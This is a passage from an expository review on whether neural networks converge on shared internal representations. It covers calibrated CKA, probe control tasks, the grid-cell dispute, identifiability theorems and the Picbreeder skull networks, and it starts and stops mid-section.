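2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
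3. Repeat the shuffling, say 200 times. Put the 200 shuffled results and the real one in order, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ. If the models are unrelated, the real result has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.
4. If the real result s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

Shuffling preserves the width, depth and internal geometry of both models and breaks only the link between each picture and its caption. Suppose two small models have a raw CKA of 0.28 and a threshold of 0.20, while two large ones have a raw CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50. Both calibrated scores are 0.10, so the large models' apparent advantage came entirely from the chance level. Calibrating each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the maximum selects for scores that are high by chance.

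Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score tracked the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (closeness of fit after the best rotation or reflection) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
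| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the networks' width and depth. In place of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships". Networks would increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, without agreeing on the distances or the overall arrangement. Two representations with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true, so this is a weaker claim than the Platonic one. They call it a refinement. They found a similar pattern with video and text, although the neighbour score rose clearly only for the two largest of four video models.

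They slightly overstate the result when they write that the trend in CKA disappears, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. The 204 pairs also draw on only three families of language models and five of vision models, so they are far from 204 independent tests. And a correlation measures how steadily a score rises with capability, not how high it gets. The neighbour score can track capability closely and still be low, as it was in Huh and colleagues' results, where it peaked at 0.16.

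Real agreement is also harder to detect with global measures, because when the chance level is very high, agreement can raise the score only a little. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reliably detected a shared signal planted in random data once the signal was strong enough. But they describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, which is different from evidence against it. More data would lower the chance level. With 100,000 captioned pictures instead of 1,024, the expected CKA between two random tables of width 8,192 would fall from 0.89 to about 0.08.

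Finally, calibration only tests whether two representations have any relationship, so two networks that respond to the same trivial property of their inputs will pass easily.

### Inputs that make different networks look alike

Similarities among the inputs can produce agreement even between untrained networks, so Cui and colleagues proposed subtracting those similarities. A poor choice of test pictures can also make two trained networks look alike when they have learned different things.

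Suppose network A represents only shape and network B represents only colour. A researcher tests both on two red circles and two blue squares. In each network, pictures of the same kind are at distance 0 and pictures of different kinds are at distance 1. The two tables of distances are identical, so their correlation, which is the RSA score, is a perfect 1. If the researcher instead uses a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, the score is −0.5. The first score was perfect only because shape and colour always went together in the pictures.

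Null calibration wouldn't catch this, because with enough red circles and blue squares, the shuffled scores would be close to zero and the real score would still be 1. Researchers can avoid the problem when they use artificial pictures by varying each property separately. Doing so is much harder with photographs, where objects, backgrounds and colours occur together in ways nobody has listed.

### Symmetries that hide agreement

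Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe the opposite error, in which networks that do the same job equally well look different. In their simplest example, four neurons represent a direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next one's. Its activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Let the preferred directions be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in network A, and 45 degrees further round in network B:

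| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

In A, every two inputs are 1.41 apart. In B, inputs in opposite directions are also 1.41 apart, but inputs at right angles are only 1 apart. No rotation can turn one representation into the other, and their CKA is 0.82. RSA is undefined here because A's distances are all equal, and a correlation can't be computed without variation.

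Yet both networks record the direction perfectly. Subtracting the activations of opposite neurons gives the input's coordinates along two axes, and a later layer can compute any angle from them. If all directions matter equally for the task, no set of preferred directions has an advantage over another, so separate training runs will produce different ones.

To see whether this happens in trained networks, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The orientation of a network's preferred directions was almost unrelated to how well it rebuilt the pictures (correlation 0.03). But the CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their orientations increased (correlation −0.91).

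The effect shrinks when many neurons have overlapping responses. In the simple example, shifting the preferred directions changes the similarity of two inputs by up to 0.5 with four neurons, but by about 0.02 with 16. But training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one experiment, 15 neurons lined up along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

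It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the similarity tables of three standard image models change as a picture rotates, but they don't claim that the different versions are equally useful to those models. Some angles matter more than others in object recognition, since most photographs are the right way up. Still, a sceptic can't take a moderate CKA as proof that two networks have found different solutions.

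### What a probe can show

A probe tests for a particular property, so it avoids some of the problems with overall similarity scores. But a probe is also a trained classifier, and it can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. For example, if a representation only distinguishes words from one another, a probe for parts of speech can memorise that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" is a verb. The probe will succeed on any two networks that keep words distinct, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that both had learned grammar.

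In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always be 17. The network can't have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can therefore predict them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

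Suppose a large probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while a simple linear probe gets 94% and 65%. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 29 for the linear probe. The linear probe's success is better evidence about the representation because that probe is much worse at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model released shortly before BERT, and found that popular kinds of probe had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective, so which layer looked best depended on the criterion. Studies that use probe accuracy alone to locate a stage of processing, and find it at similar depths in several models, could therefore be comparing how easily probes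 memorise words at each depth. Tenney and colleagues partly avoided this with BERT by measuring improvement over layer 0, where a probe can already memorise individual words.

Selectivity has limits too. It can be low even when the property is present, since a large probe may be good at both memorising and reading. And like any other success with a probe, high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property.

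### Grid cells and the choice of design

Researchers choose which networks to build as well as how to analyse them. If they keep adjusting a design until it gives the result they expected, and publish only that version, readers won't see the versions that didn't. The best-documented dispute about this concerns grid cells.

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They seem to support path integration, the tracking of one's position by adding up one's movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported that networks trained to locate themselves developed units with grid-like responses, and Banino and colleagues reported similar units in *Nature* that year. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A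 unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, then offered a mathematical explanation. If networks that had only learned to navigate did develop such an unusual pattern, it would be one of the most striking examples of convergence between networks and brains.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often this happens. Each network received its starting position in a simulated square room, 2.2 metres across, and then its velocity at every step. A network counted as successful if its position estimates were off by less than 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track their position, but few developed grids. The true rate is probably lower, because Schaeffer and colleagues focused on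 settings close to those that had already produced grids.

The form in which a network had to output its position mattered most. Grids didn't develop in networks that output coordinates, or in networks with a set of output units whose responses each peaked at one location and fell off smoothly in a Gaussian bump. Grids appeared when each bump had a dip around it, but only for certain shapes of dip.

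### How the target produces the grid

As with the circle of months, the strongest waves set the pattern, but here the researchers' choice of output determines which waves are strongest. A bump with a dip is a tall, narrow Gaussian minus a lower, wider one. In one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency f in this shape is proportional to

α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² f²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² f²/2),

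where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the narrow Gaussian, and α_I and σ_I are those of the wide one. Take heights of 1 and 0.5 and widths of 1 and 2:

| Frequency | Bump alone | Bump with a dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For the bump alone, the strongest component is constant, so no pattern repeats across the room. Adding the dip makes waves with a frequency near 1 the strongest. In two dimensions, three such waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, training favors this combination when the network's activations can't be negative.

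Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers had in effect built the grid into the target. Several of their other results support this. The width of the bump set the spacing of the grid, and nearly every network had just one spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells, called modules, with different spacings. The output units were meant to imitate place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations. Real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and many fire in more than one place. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units this variety, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids disappeared. They also found that three of the earlier papers described one formula for the dip while the code used another, and the published formula didn't produce grids.

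One earlier result seemed hard to reconcile with this criticism. Nayebi and colleagues had used weighted sums of units in such networks to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex, and the predictions were almost as accurate as those made from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the fit depended on how many directions the networks' activity varied in, because weighted sums can fit more patterns when there are more directions. They measured this number as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the main directions. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. As they suspected, types of network with higher values predicted the recordings better.

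They caution that this correlation isn't strong evidence, and a richer representation could also be a genuinely better model of the brain. But a later paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), reports that two other groups found similar relationships in vision and hearing. If the explanation is right, it also weakens some of the evidence that image classifiers resemble the visual cortex, because that evidence comes from the same kind of prediction.

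### The defenders' reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids appear robustly when their theory predicts them and don't appear when it predicts they won't. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of fragility, since the absence of grids doesn't refute a theory that predicted it.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction*, Schaeffer and colleagues answer that their main complaint was always about the claim that path integration produces the grids, not about fragility. They object to that claim because the theory is about the training targets. Their most telling example comes from Sorscher and colleagues' own work, in which simple autoencoders trained on the same targets developed grids even though they received no velocity input and so had no movements to add up.

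The two groups also disagree about the experiments. The defenders found that grids were robust to the width of the bump, but they varied it only between 11 and 13 centimetres. The critics found that grids were highly sensitive to the width when they varied it between 8 and 20 centimetres, so both could be right. The defenders also released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian bumps. The critics found that these lattices disappeared when they changed the optimiser or reduced the rate at which training randomly switches units off, although the networks still tracked their position. The critics' networks often didn't develop grids even inside the range where the theory predicts them, so the theory seems to give a necessary but not sufficient condition.

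Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and consider sensitivity to settings "clearly not fatal", because the brain could simply have the right settings. They see the dip as a much bigger problem. Plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better, and there is currently no evidence for the link between place cells and grid cells that the theory needs.

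But they also find that path integration aligns the grids, which the targets don't do. Models that only encode position in this way produce grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which experiments haven't found in animals. In a real module, all the cells have the same lattice shifted to different positions, which makes it easy for the animal to update its position. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that theories can explain several aligned modules if they combine path integration with a code that a nonlinear decoder can read and with biological limits, such as the fact that firing rates can't be negative.

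So the early reports were right that navigation has something to do with grid cells, but their networks were poor evidence for it. According to a reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, researchers can use such a model to test what grid cells are for if they already know the brain's constraints, or to find the constraints if they already know what grid cells are for. Critics say researchers in the early studies tried to do both at once, which left them free to adjust the constraints until path integration gave the expected hexagons.

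## Whether the same behaviour requires the same internal representation

The grid-cell dispute showed that success at a task doesn't guarantee a particular internal pattern. But success is a loose standard of same behaviour, because two networks can both do well and still make different mistakes. If two networks gave exactly the same output for every possible input, would their intermediate representations have to match?

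The same behaviour does not in general require the same internal representation, and a very small network is enough to prove this. The dispute is about trained networks, where the requirements of the task and the biases of the training method may together allow representations to differ much less.

### A hidden layer that can stretch for free

Consider a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. The first layer turns the input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Now choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

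W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before, but the hidden representation has changed from h to Qh.

For example, suppose the input is two numbers and both weight matrices are the identity, so the network copies its input. Let Q be diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from (0, 0) in the original hidden layer, but in the stretched one, (1, 0) is a hundred times as far away as (0, 1). If the inputs vary equally and independently in both directions, the CKA between the two hidden layers is only 0.71, although the networks give the same output for every input.

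Training often includes weight decay, which in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty rules out some of the alternatives:

| Version | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| Stretched by Q | 10 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 200.02 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Four of size 0.71 | Four of size 0.71 | 4 |

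No version has a sum below 4, so the penalty rules out the stretching but not rotation. The smallest weights therefore fix the distances between hidden representations, but not what any single neuron does.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every perfect solution for networks of this kind. The hidden layer has more freedom than Q alone provides, because it can also carry task-irrelevant information, as long as the second layer cancels it. In one example, the network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. But among solutions with the smallest weights, the geometry was unique up to rotation and reflection, and it partly matched the hierarchy.

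The geometry also depends on what the penalty applies to. Suppose a second network must output the same two numbers as the copying network, but receives the first one in smaller units, so that this input is 100 times as large. To keep its weights small, the second network divides this input by 10 in each layer, so its hidden layer contains 10 times the original number, while the first network's hidden layer contains the number itself. Both networks have the smallest possible weights and give the same answers, but no rotation can turn one hidden layer into the other. Penalizing the hidden activations and the second-layer weights instead would have given them the same geometry.

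*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) finds a similar problem in deeper linear networks. Weight decay prevents perfect agreement because each network's representation still depends on an arbitrary transformation. Without weight decay, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, can produce perfect agreement. Idealised training with infinitely small steps can't, because the resulting representations still depend partly on the starting weights. If this carries over to ordinary networks, agreement could depend on details of training unrelated to behaviour.

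### What makes one geometry better than another

If so many different representations can produce the same behaviour, researchers need to explain why those in trained networks don't look more arbitrary. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages of representations that follow the structure of the task.

In a linear network, neither better performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs favours a particular hidden geometry. Both depend only on the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁, and networks with very different hidden representations can have the same product.

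Noise in the weights affects the two versions of the copying network differently. If independent random errors with variance s² are added to all the weights, and s is small, the expected squared error in the output, averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), is about 4s² for the identity version and 200.02s² for the stretched one. The coefficients 4 and 200.02 are the sums of squared weights from the table. The stretched network has the larger error because its second layer multiplies some errors from the first layer by 10, and its first layer passes on a number 10 times as large, which magnifies the effect of errors in the second layer's weights.

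Braun and colleagues proved that, in general, resistance to weight noise selects solutions with small hidden activations and small second-layer weights, and that these solutions share one geometry. Brains have noisy synapses, and artificial networks often train with methods that favour small weights, so both might arrive at similar representations. Braun and colleagues describe this as an inductive bias rather than a consequence of performing the same function.

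Braun and colleagues then tried a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. After ordinary training from small weights, its representations reflected the digit classes. A further optimisation rearranged its activations for 1,024 training pictures until the table of activations looked like an image of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training picture. The networks before and after this step agreed only on the labels, not on the exact outputs. But they could also change how similar the representations of different inputs were while preserving the outputs exactly, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on later layers.

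A defender of convergence can fairly dismiss the ignored neurons, because the part of the representation that the network uses hasn't changed. The elephants are harder to dismiss, but they came from a deliberate search, so they show which representations are compatible with the behaviour but not which ones ordinary training is likely to produce.

Similar representations don't imply similar behaviour either. If we change only W₂, the hidden layer stays the same but the network computes a different function. Braun and colleagues also used linear maps to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, as neuroscientists do when they compare classifiers with the visual cortex. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which kinds of solution the networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

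### When predictions fix the last layer

Many networks have a feature that the copying network lacks, which is that they turn scores for a fixed set of outputs into probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of such models, identical predictions do determine the last hidden representation up to a linear map. Their theorem has four conditions:

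1. Each model gives the input x a vector f(x) and each possible output y a vector g(y). It scores the output by the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the probability of y is exp(f(x)·g(y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidate outputs.
2. The vectors in both models have the same number of dimensions, M.
3. Both models assign exactly the same probability to every candidate output for every input.
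4. The outputs are diverse enough. There must be M pairs of outputs for which the differences g(y) − g(y′) point in M linearly independent directions, in both models. This takes at least M + 1 outputs. If the candidates vary from one input to the next, every input must allow such a set of pairs.

The family includes GPT-2, BERT, many image classifiers and some contrastive learners. In a language model, f(x) is the representation just before the final scores, and g(y) is the vector for a possible next token.

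The proof is short. When we divide the probabilities of two outputs, the sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = (g(y) − g(y′))·f(x).

If two models make the same predictions, these log odds are equal in both. Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation connecting f(x) in one model with f(x) in the other. M independent pairs give M equations for M unknown coordinates, so each representation determines the other. The same equations hold for every input, so a single linear map converts all of one model's representations into the other's.

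Suppose a weather model with M = 2 predicts sun, rain or snow. In model A, the vectors for these outputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In model B, they are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). For one input, both models give log odds of 1 for rain over sun and 2 for snow over sun. Model A must then represent the input as (1, 2) and model B as (0, 1). For any input on which the models give the same log odds, if A's representation is (a, b), B's is (a − b/2, b/2).

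Language models easily have enough outputs (GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 dimensions), but many image classifiers don't. A classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer has at most nine independent differences between outputs, so its predictions leave at least 503 directions of the representation unconstrained. Even where the theorem applies, it allows any amount of stretching, so two last layers could meet all its conditions and still have a mediocre CKA or different nearest neighbours.

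Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a measure based on canonical correlation. As they expected, the last layers matched better than three earlier ones. This isn't a strict test, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions. Usama and Chang found less agreement in the later layers of language models when they used CKA. Both results could be right, since CKA counts stretching as a difference and canonical correlation doesn't. The results might also differ because Usama and Chang compared a wider range of models.

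### Nearly equal predictions

No two separately trained networks make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem matters in practice only if nearly equal predictions give nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that networks with nearly equal predictions can have representations that are not nearly equivalent.

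They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [p(y|x)/p′(y|x)] when outputs are drawn from the first model, p. It is zero only if the predictions are identical, and it gives very little weight to outputs that are unlikely under p.

Two models might classify a picture of a truck almost identically. One gives "truck" a probability of 99.98%, "car" 0.019% and "horse" 0.001%. The other gives "truck" the same probability but swaps the other two. The KL divergence between these predictions is only about 0.0005. But the log odds of "car" over "horse" are 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second. The proof of the linear theorem depends on these log odds, so a difference that hardly affects the predictions can greatly change the representation.

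Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a general construction. All the output vectors have the same length, ρ, and each input's vector points most nearly towards its correct output. In the second model, the output vectors swap places, and the cluster of inputs belonging to each output moves with it. Both models still prefer the same outputs, but different clusters are now neighbours. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of their answers and their predictions converge, while the input representations stay exactly as they were:

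| Length ρ of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A canonical correlation of 1 would mean that a linear map converts one representation into the other. If every training input has one correct label, two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with completely different representations. The loss constrains language models somewhat more, since many passages have several plausible continuations and their relative odds affect the loss. But most of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are very unlikely in any given place, and how the model ranks them has almost no effect on the loss.

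There is weaker evidence that trained networks can behave the same way with different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found two with almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55 between their representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one representation, and between cars and horses in the other. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. The last representation also had only two dimensions, so each of the ten clusters could have very few neighbours. With hundreds of dimensions, trucks could easily be near cars, ships and horses at once.

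Nielsen and colleagues also found a condition under which similar predictions do guarantee similar representations. They defined a distance between predictions that counts disagreements about unlikely outputs as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representations and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose predictions were about 1.55 apart, and about 0.00065 for a model with 768 dimensions, so the guarantee is currently far too weak to apply to real language models.

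In a simpler task with artificial data, they trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 neurons, using 20 random starts for each width. Wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other by the new distance, and their representations were also more similar. The theorem doesn't explain why wider networks learn closer predictions, but the result fits the view that larger networks share a preference for particular solutions.

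### Intermediate layers and the true variables

These theorems concern only the last hidden layer, whereas most claims about convergence concern earlier layers. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to intermediate layers and distinguished two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces it, up to a stated transformation. It is structurally identifiable if every run also recovers the variables that generated the data. If every run represented a patient's temperature and pulse as the same two mixtures of both, the runs would agree, but neither coordinate would represent temperature or pulse alone.

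Their theorem about agreement across runs splits a network into an encoder, which produces the intermediate representation, and a decoder, which turns it into the output. It assumes that all optimal networks have the same outputs. It also assumes that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, whether it stretches them or shrinks them. The intermediate representations of two runs then match, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

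ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. If L is 0, the decoder preserves distances exactly. Both hidden layers must then have the same geometry as the shared outputs, and so the same geometry as each other. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. The stretched copying network has a decoder that changes distances by a factor of 10, so L is 9 and the square root is 9.9. The theorem therefore allows the disagreement that the example produced.

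Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether trained networks satisfy this assumption. They note that common training methods push layers towards preserving distances, but there is good reason to doubt the assumption for classifiers. A classifier should give the same answer to thousands of different cat pictures, so somewhere between the input and the output it must shrink the differences between them. The assumption is much more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to reproduce all those differences in its output.

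Nelson and colleagues also compared finished networks that had the same architecture and training data but came from separate runs. They found the best map between each pair of representations and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter:

| Pair of networks | Error after rotation, shift and scaling | Error after any linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.150 | 0.131 |
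| Masked autoencoders (images) | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Nelson and colleagues take these results to support the theory, but the pattern is a little odd. Rotation did nearly as well as a general linear map for the language models, although Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows any linear map. The new theorem predicts that rotation is enough for the masked autoencoders, but a general linear map cut the error by two thirds. A general map always fits at least as well because it has more adjustable numbers, but such a large improvement suggests that the two networks had stretched some directions differently.

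Recovering the true variables requires further assumptions about the world. The variables must be independent and not follow a bell curve, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance requirement, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The autoencoder must also rebuild its inputs perfectly. Independent component analysis, the method that found edges in photographs, can then recover the variables, but not their order or signs.

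Adding this analysis to a plain autoencoder raised its score from 0.39 to 0.65 on four datasets of rendered scenes and robot photographs with known variables. The score measures how cleanly each coordinate tracks one variable. Nelson and colleagues used the known variables to choose the best version of each model, so this is a best case. Nobody has a list of the true variables for photographs and text from the internet, and the assumption that those variables are independent seems very doubtful. For such data, it is much easier to establish that different runs agree than that they recover the true variables.

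### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of networks that behave the same but have different internal representations. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows everything the network does. Plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture.

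One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would parent the next generation. Nobody set a target, and the networks grew more complex over time. One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in standard layers, then gave a second network the same architecture with random weights and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull, until the two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

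In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, the hidden layers contained irregular patches, symmetry appeared only in the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, here the symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect each other.

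Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network contained the same features as the Picbreeder network in a rotated form, as the two edge-detecting networks did. They looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and they changed the weights in random directions. The SGD network still looked fractured. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder pictures.

This is good evidence that behaviour alone doesn't determine the internal representation, even when two networks' outputs match over the whole range of inputs. It is much weaker evidence against convergence between ordinary networks, because the two skull networks came from completely different kinds of search. Two networks trained with SGD might be fractured in similar ways. Drawing one picture is also an easy task, and the contravariance principle predicts that easy tasks have many solutions.

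Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. As an early sign, they report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. If the model had one mechanism for addition, the objects shouldn't matter. But three trials are very few, and a shared mechanism could also give a wrong answer if it received bad inputs. Kumar and colleagues concede that such errors are harder to find in larger models, but they point to the skull as evidence that correct behaviour can hide a fractured representation.

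The hypothesis makes the testable prediction that less fractured networks should learn new things more easily. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tested a related idea by adding a term to the training objective meant to encourage unified representations. It studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. With the added term, transformers grokked in fewer than a tenth of the steps they needed with weight decay alone. That is encouraging, but faster learning doesn't by itself show that the representations became unified, since the term could have helped in other ways.

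### Why stitching can succeed anyway

Successful stitching shows that one network can use another's representation, but the two representations may still be very different, as the linear networks show. If two of these networks, A and B, solve the same task perfectly, a linear map can connect B's first layer to A's second layer without any loss in performance. The map computes the answer from B's hidden layer, just as B's own second layer does, and then produces a hidden representation from which A's second layer gives that answer. Such a representation always exists, because A produces every one of those answers itself. The stitching penalty is therefore zero for every such pair, however different their hidden representations are.

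The same thing can happen in a deep network wherever a linear map can extract the answer from the donor's representation. This probably helps explain how Smith and colleagues could stitch clustered noise into image classifiers, because clusters that correspond to classes contain the answer. Low stitching penalties in late layers are therefore weak evidence of similar representations. They are stronger evidence in early layers, where a linear map usually can't extract the answer and the receiving network still has to do most of the computation.

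### What would settle the question

Theory can't yet settle whether trained deep networks that behave the same way must share the same internal representation. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most identifiability results assume infinite data and complete training, and that the theory doesn't account for the starting weights. Researchers would need to test separately which representations can produce the behaviour and which of those training tends to produce.

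Researchers could test whether the same behaviour requires the same representation by training a second language model to match the first one's probabilities for all tokens, including unlikely ones, while penalising similarity between the two models' middle layers. Qian and Pehlevan's experiment on recurrent networks is a good template. If the second model matched the first on unfamiliar text despite having very different middle layers, we would know that the same behaviour doesn't require the same representation at that scale. If no such model were found, the result would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed a solution. It would help to record how much the weights grew and how much more fragile the model became as the penalty increased. Large increases would explain why ordinary training avoids the alternative representations.

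Testing which representations training tends to produce requires many ordinary training runs that differ in one setting at a time, such as weight decay, weight noise or batch size. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that weight noise should make representations more alike. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* suggests that weight decay could make them less alike when the networks receive differently encoded data. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies how SGD selects among different ways of implementing the same function, and similar experiments on image and language models would show whether the linear theory is a useful guide. Researchers should also measure how much later layers stretch and shrink distances, since Nelson and colleagues' guarantee depends on it.

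Researchers could begin with the skull, which would take little compute. They could train a hundred networks with SGD, from different random starts, to reproduce the image, then compare their hidden layers with each other and with those of the Picbreeder network. If all hundred were fractured in the same way, the agreement would come from training, since the picture doesn't require it. If each was fractured differently, researchers could infer very little about a network's internals from its behaviour, even with the architecture, data and training method held fixed.

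## Whether models agree in detail or only in outline

Two models can both place a photograph of a car near other photographs of cars but differ on which car it most resembles. The main test behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis does little to distinguish agreement about broad categories from agreement about such details. Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each picture and caption in a collection of only 1,024 pairs. The level of detail such a test covers depends on the size of the collection as well as the number of neighbours.

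### Ten neighbours among a thousand, or among millions

Suppose that 1% of the pictures in a collection show cars. Two models agree perfectly about which pictures those are, but each arranges the cars in its own unrelated way. For a picture of a car, the neighbour score would be about:

| Other pictures | Cars among them | Neighbours compared (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
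| 15 million | 150,000 | 10 | 0.00007 |
| 15 million | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1 |

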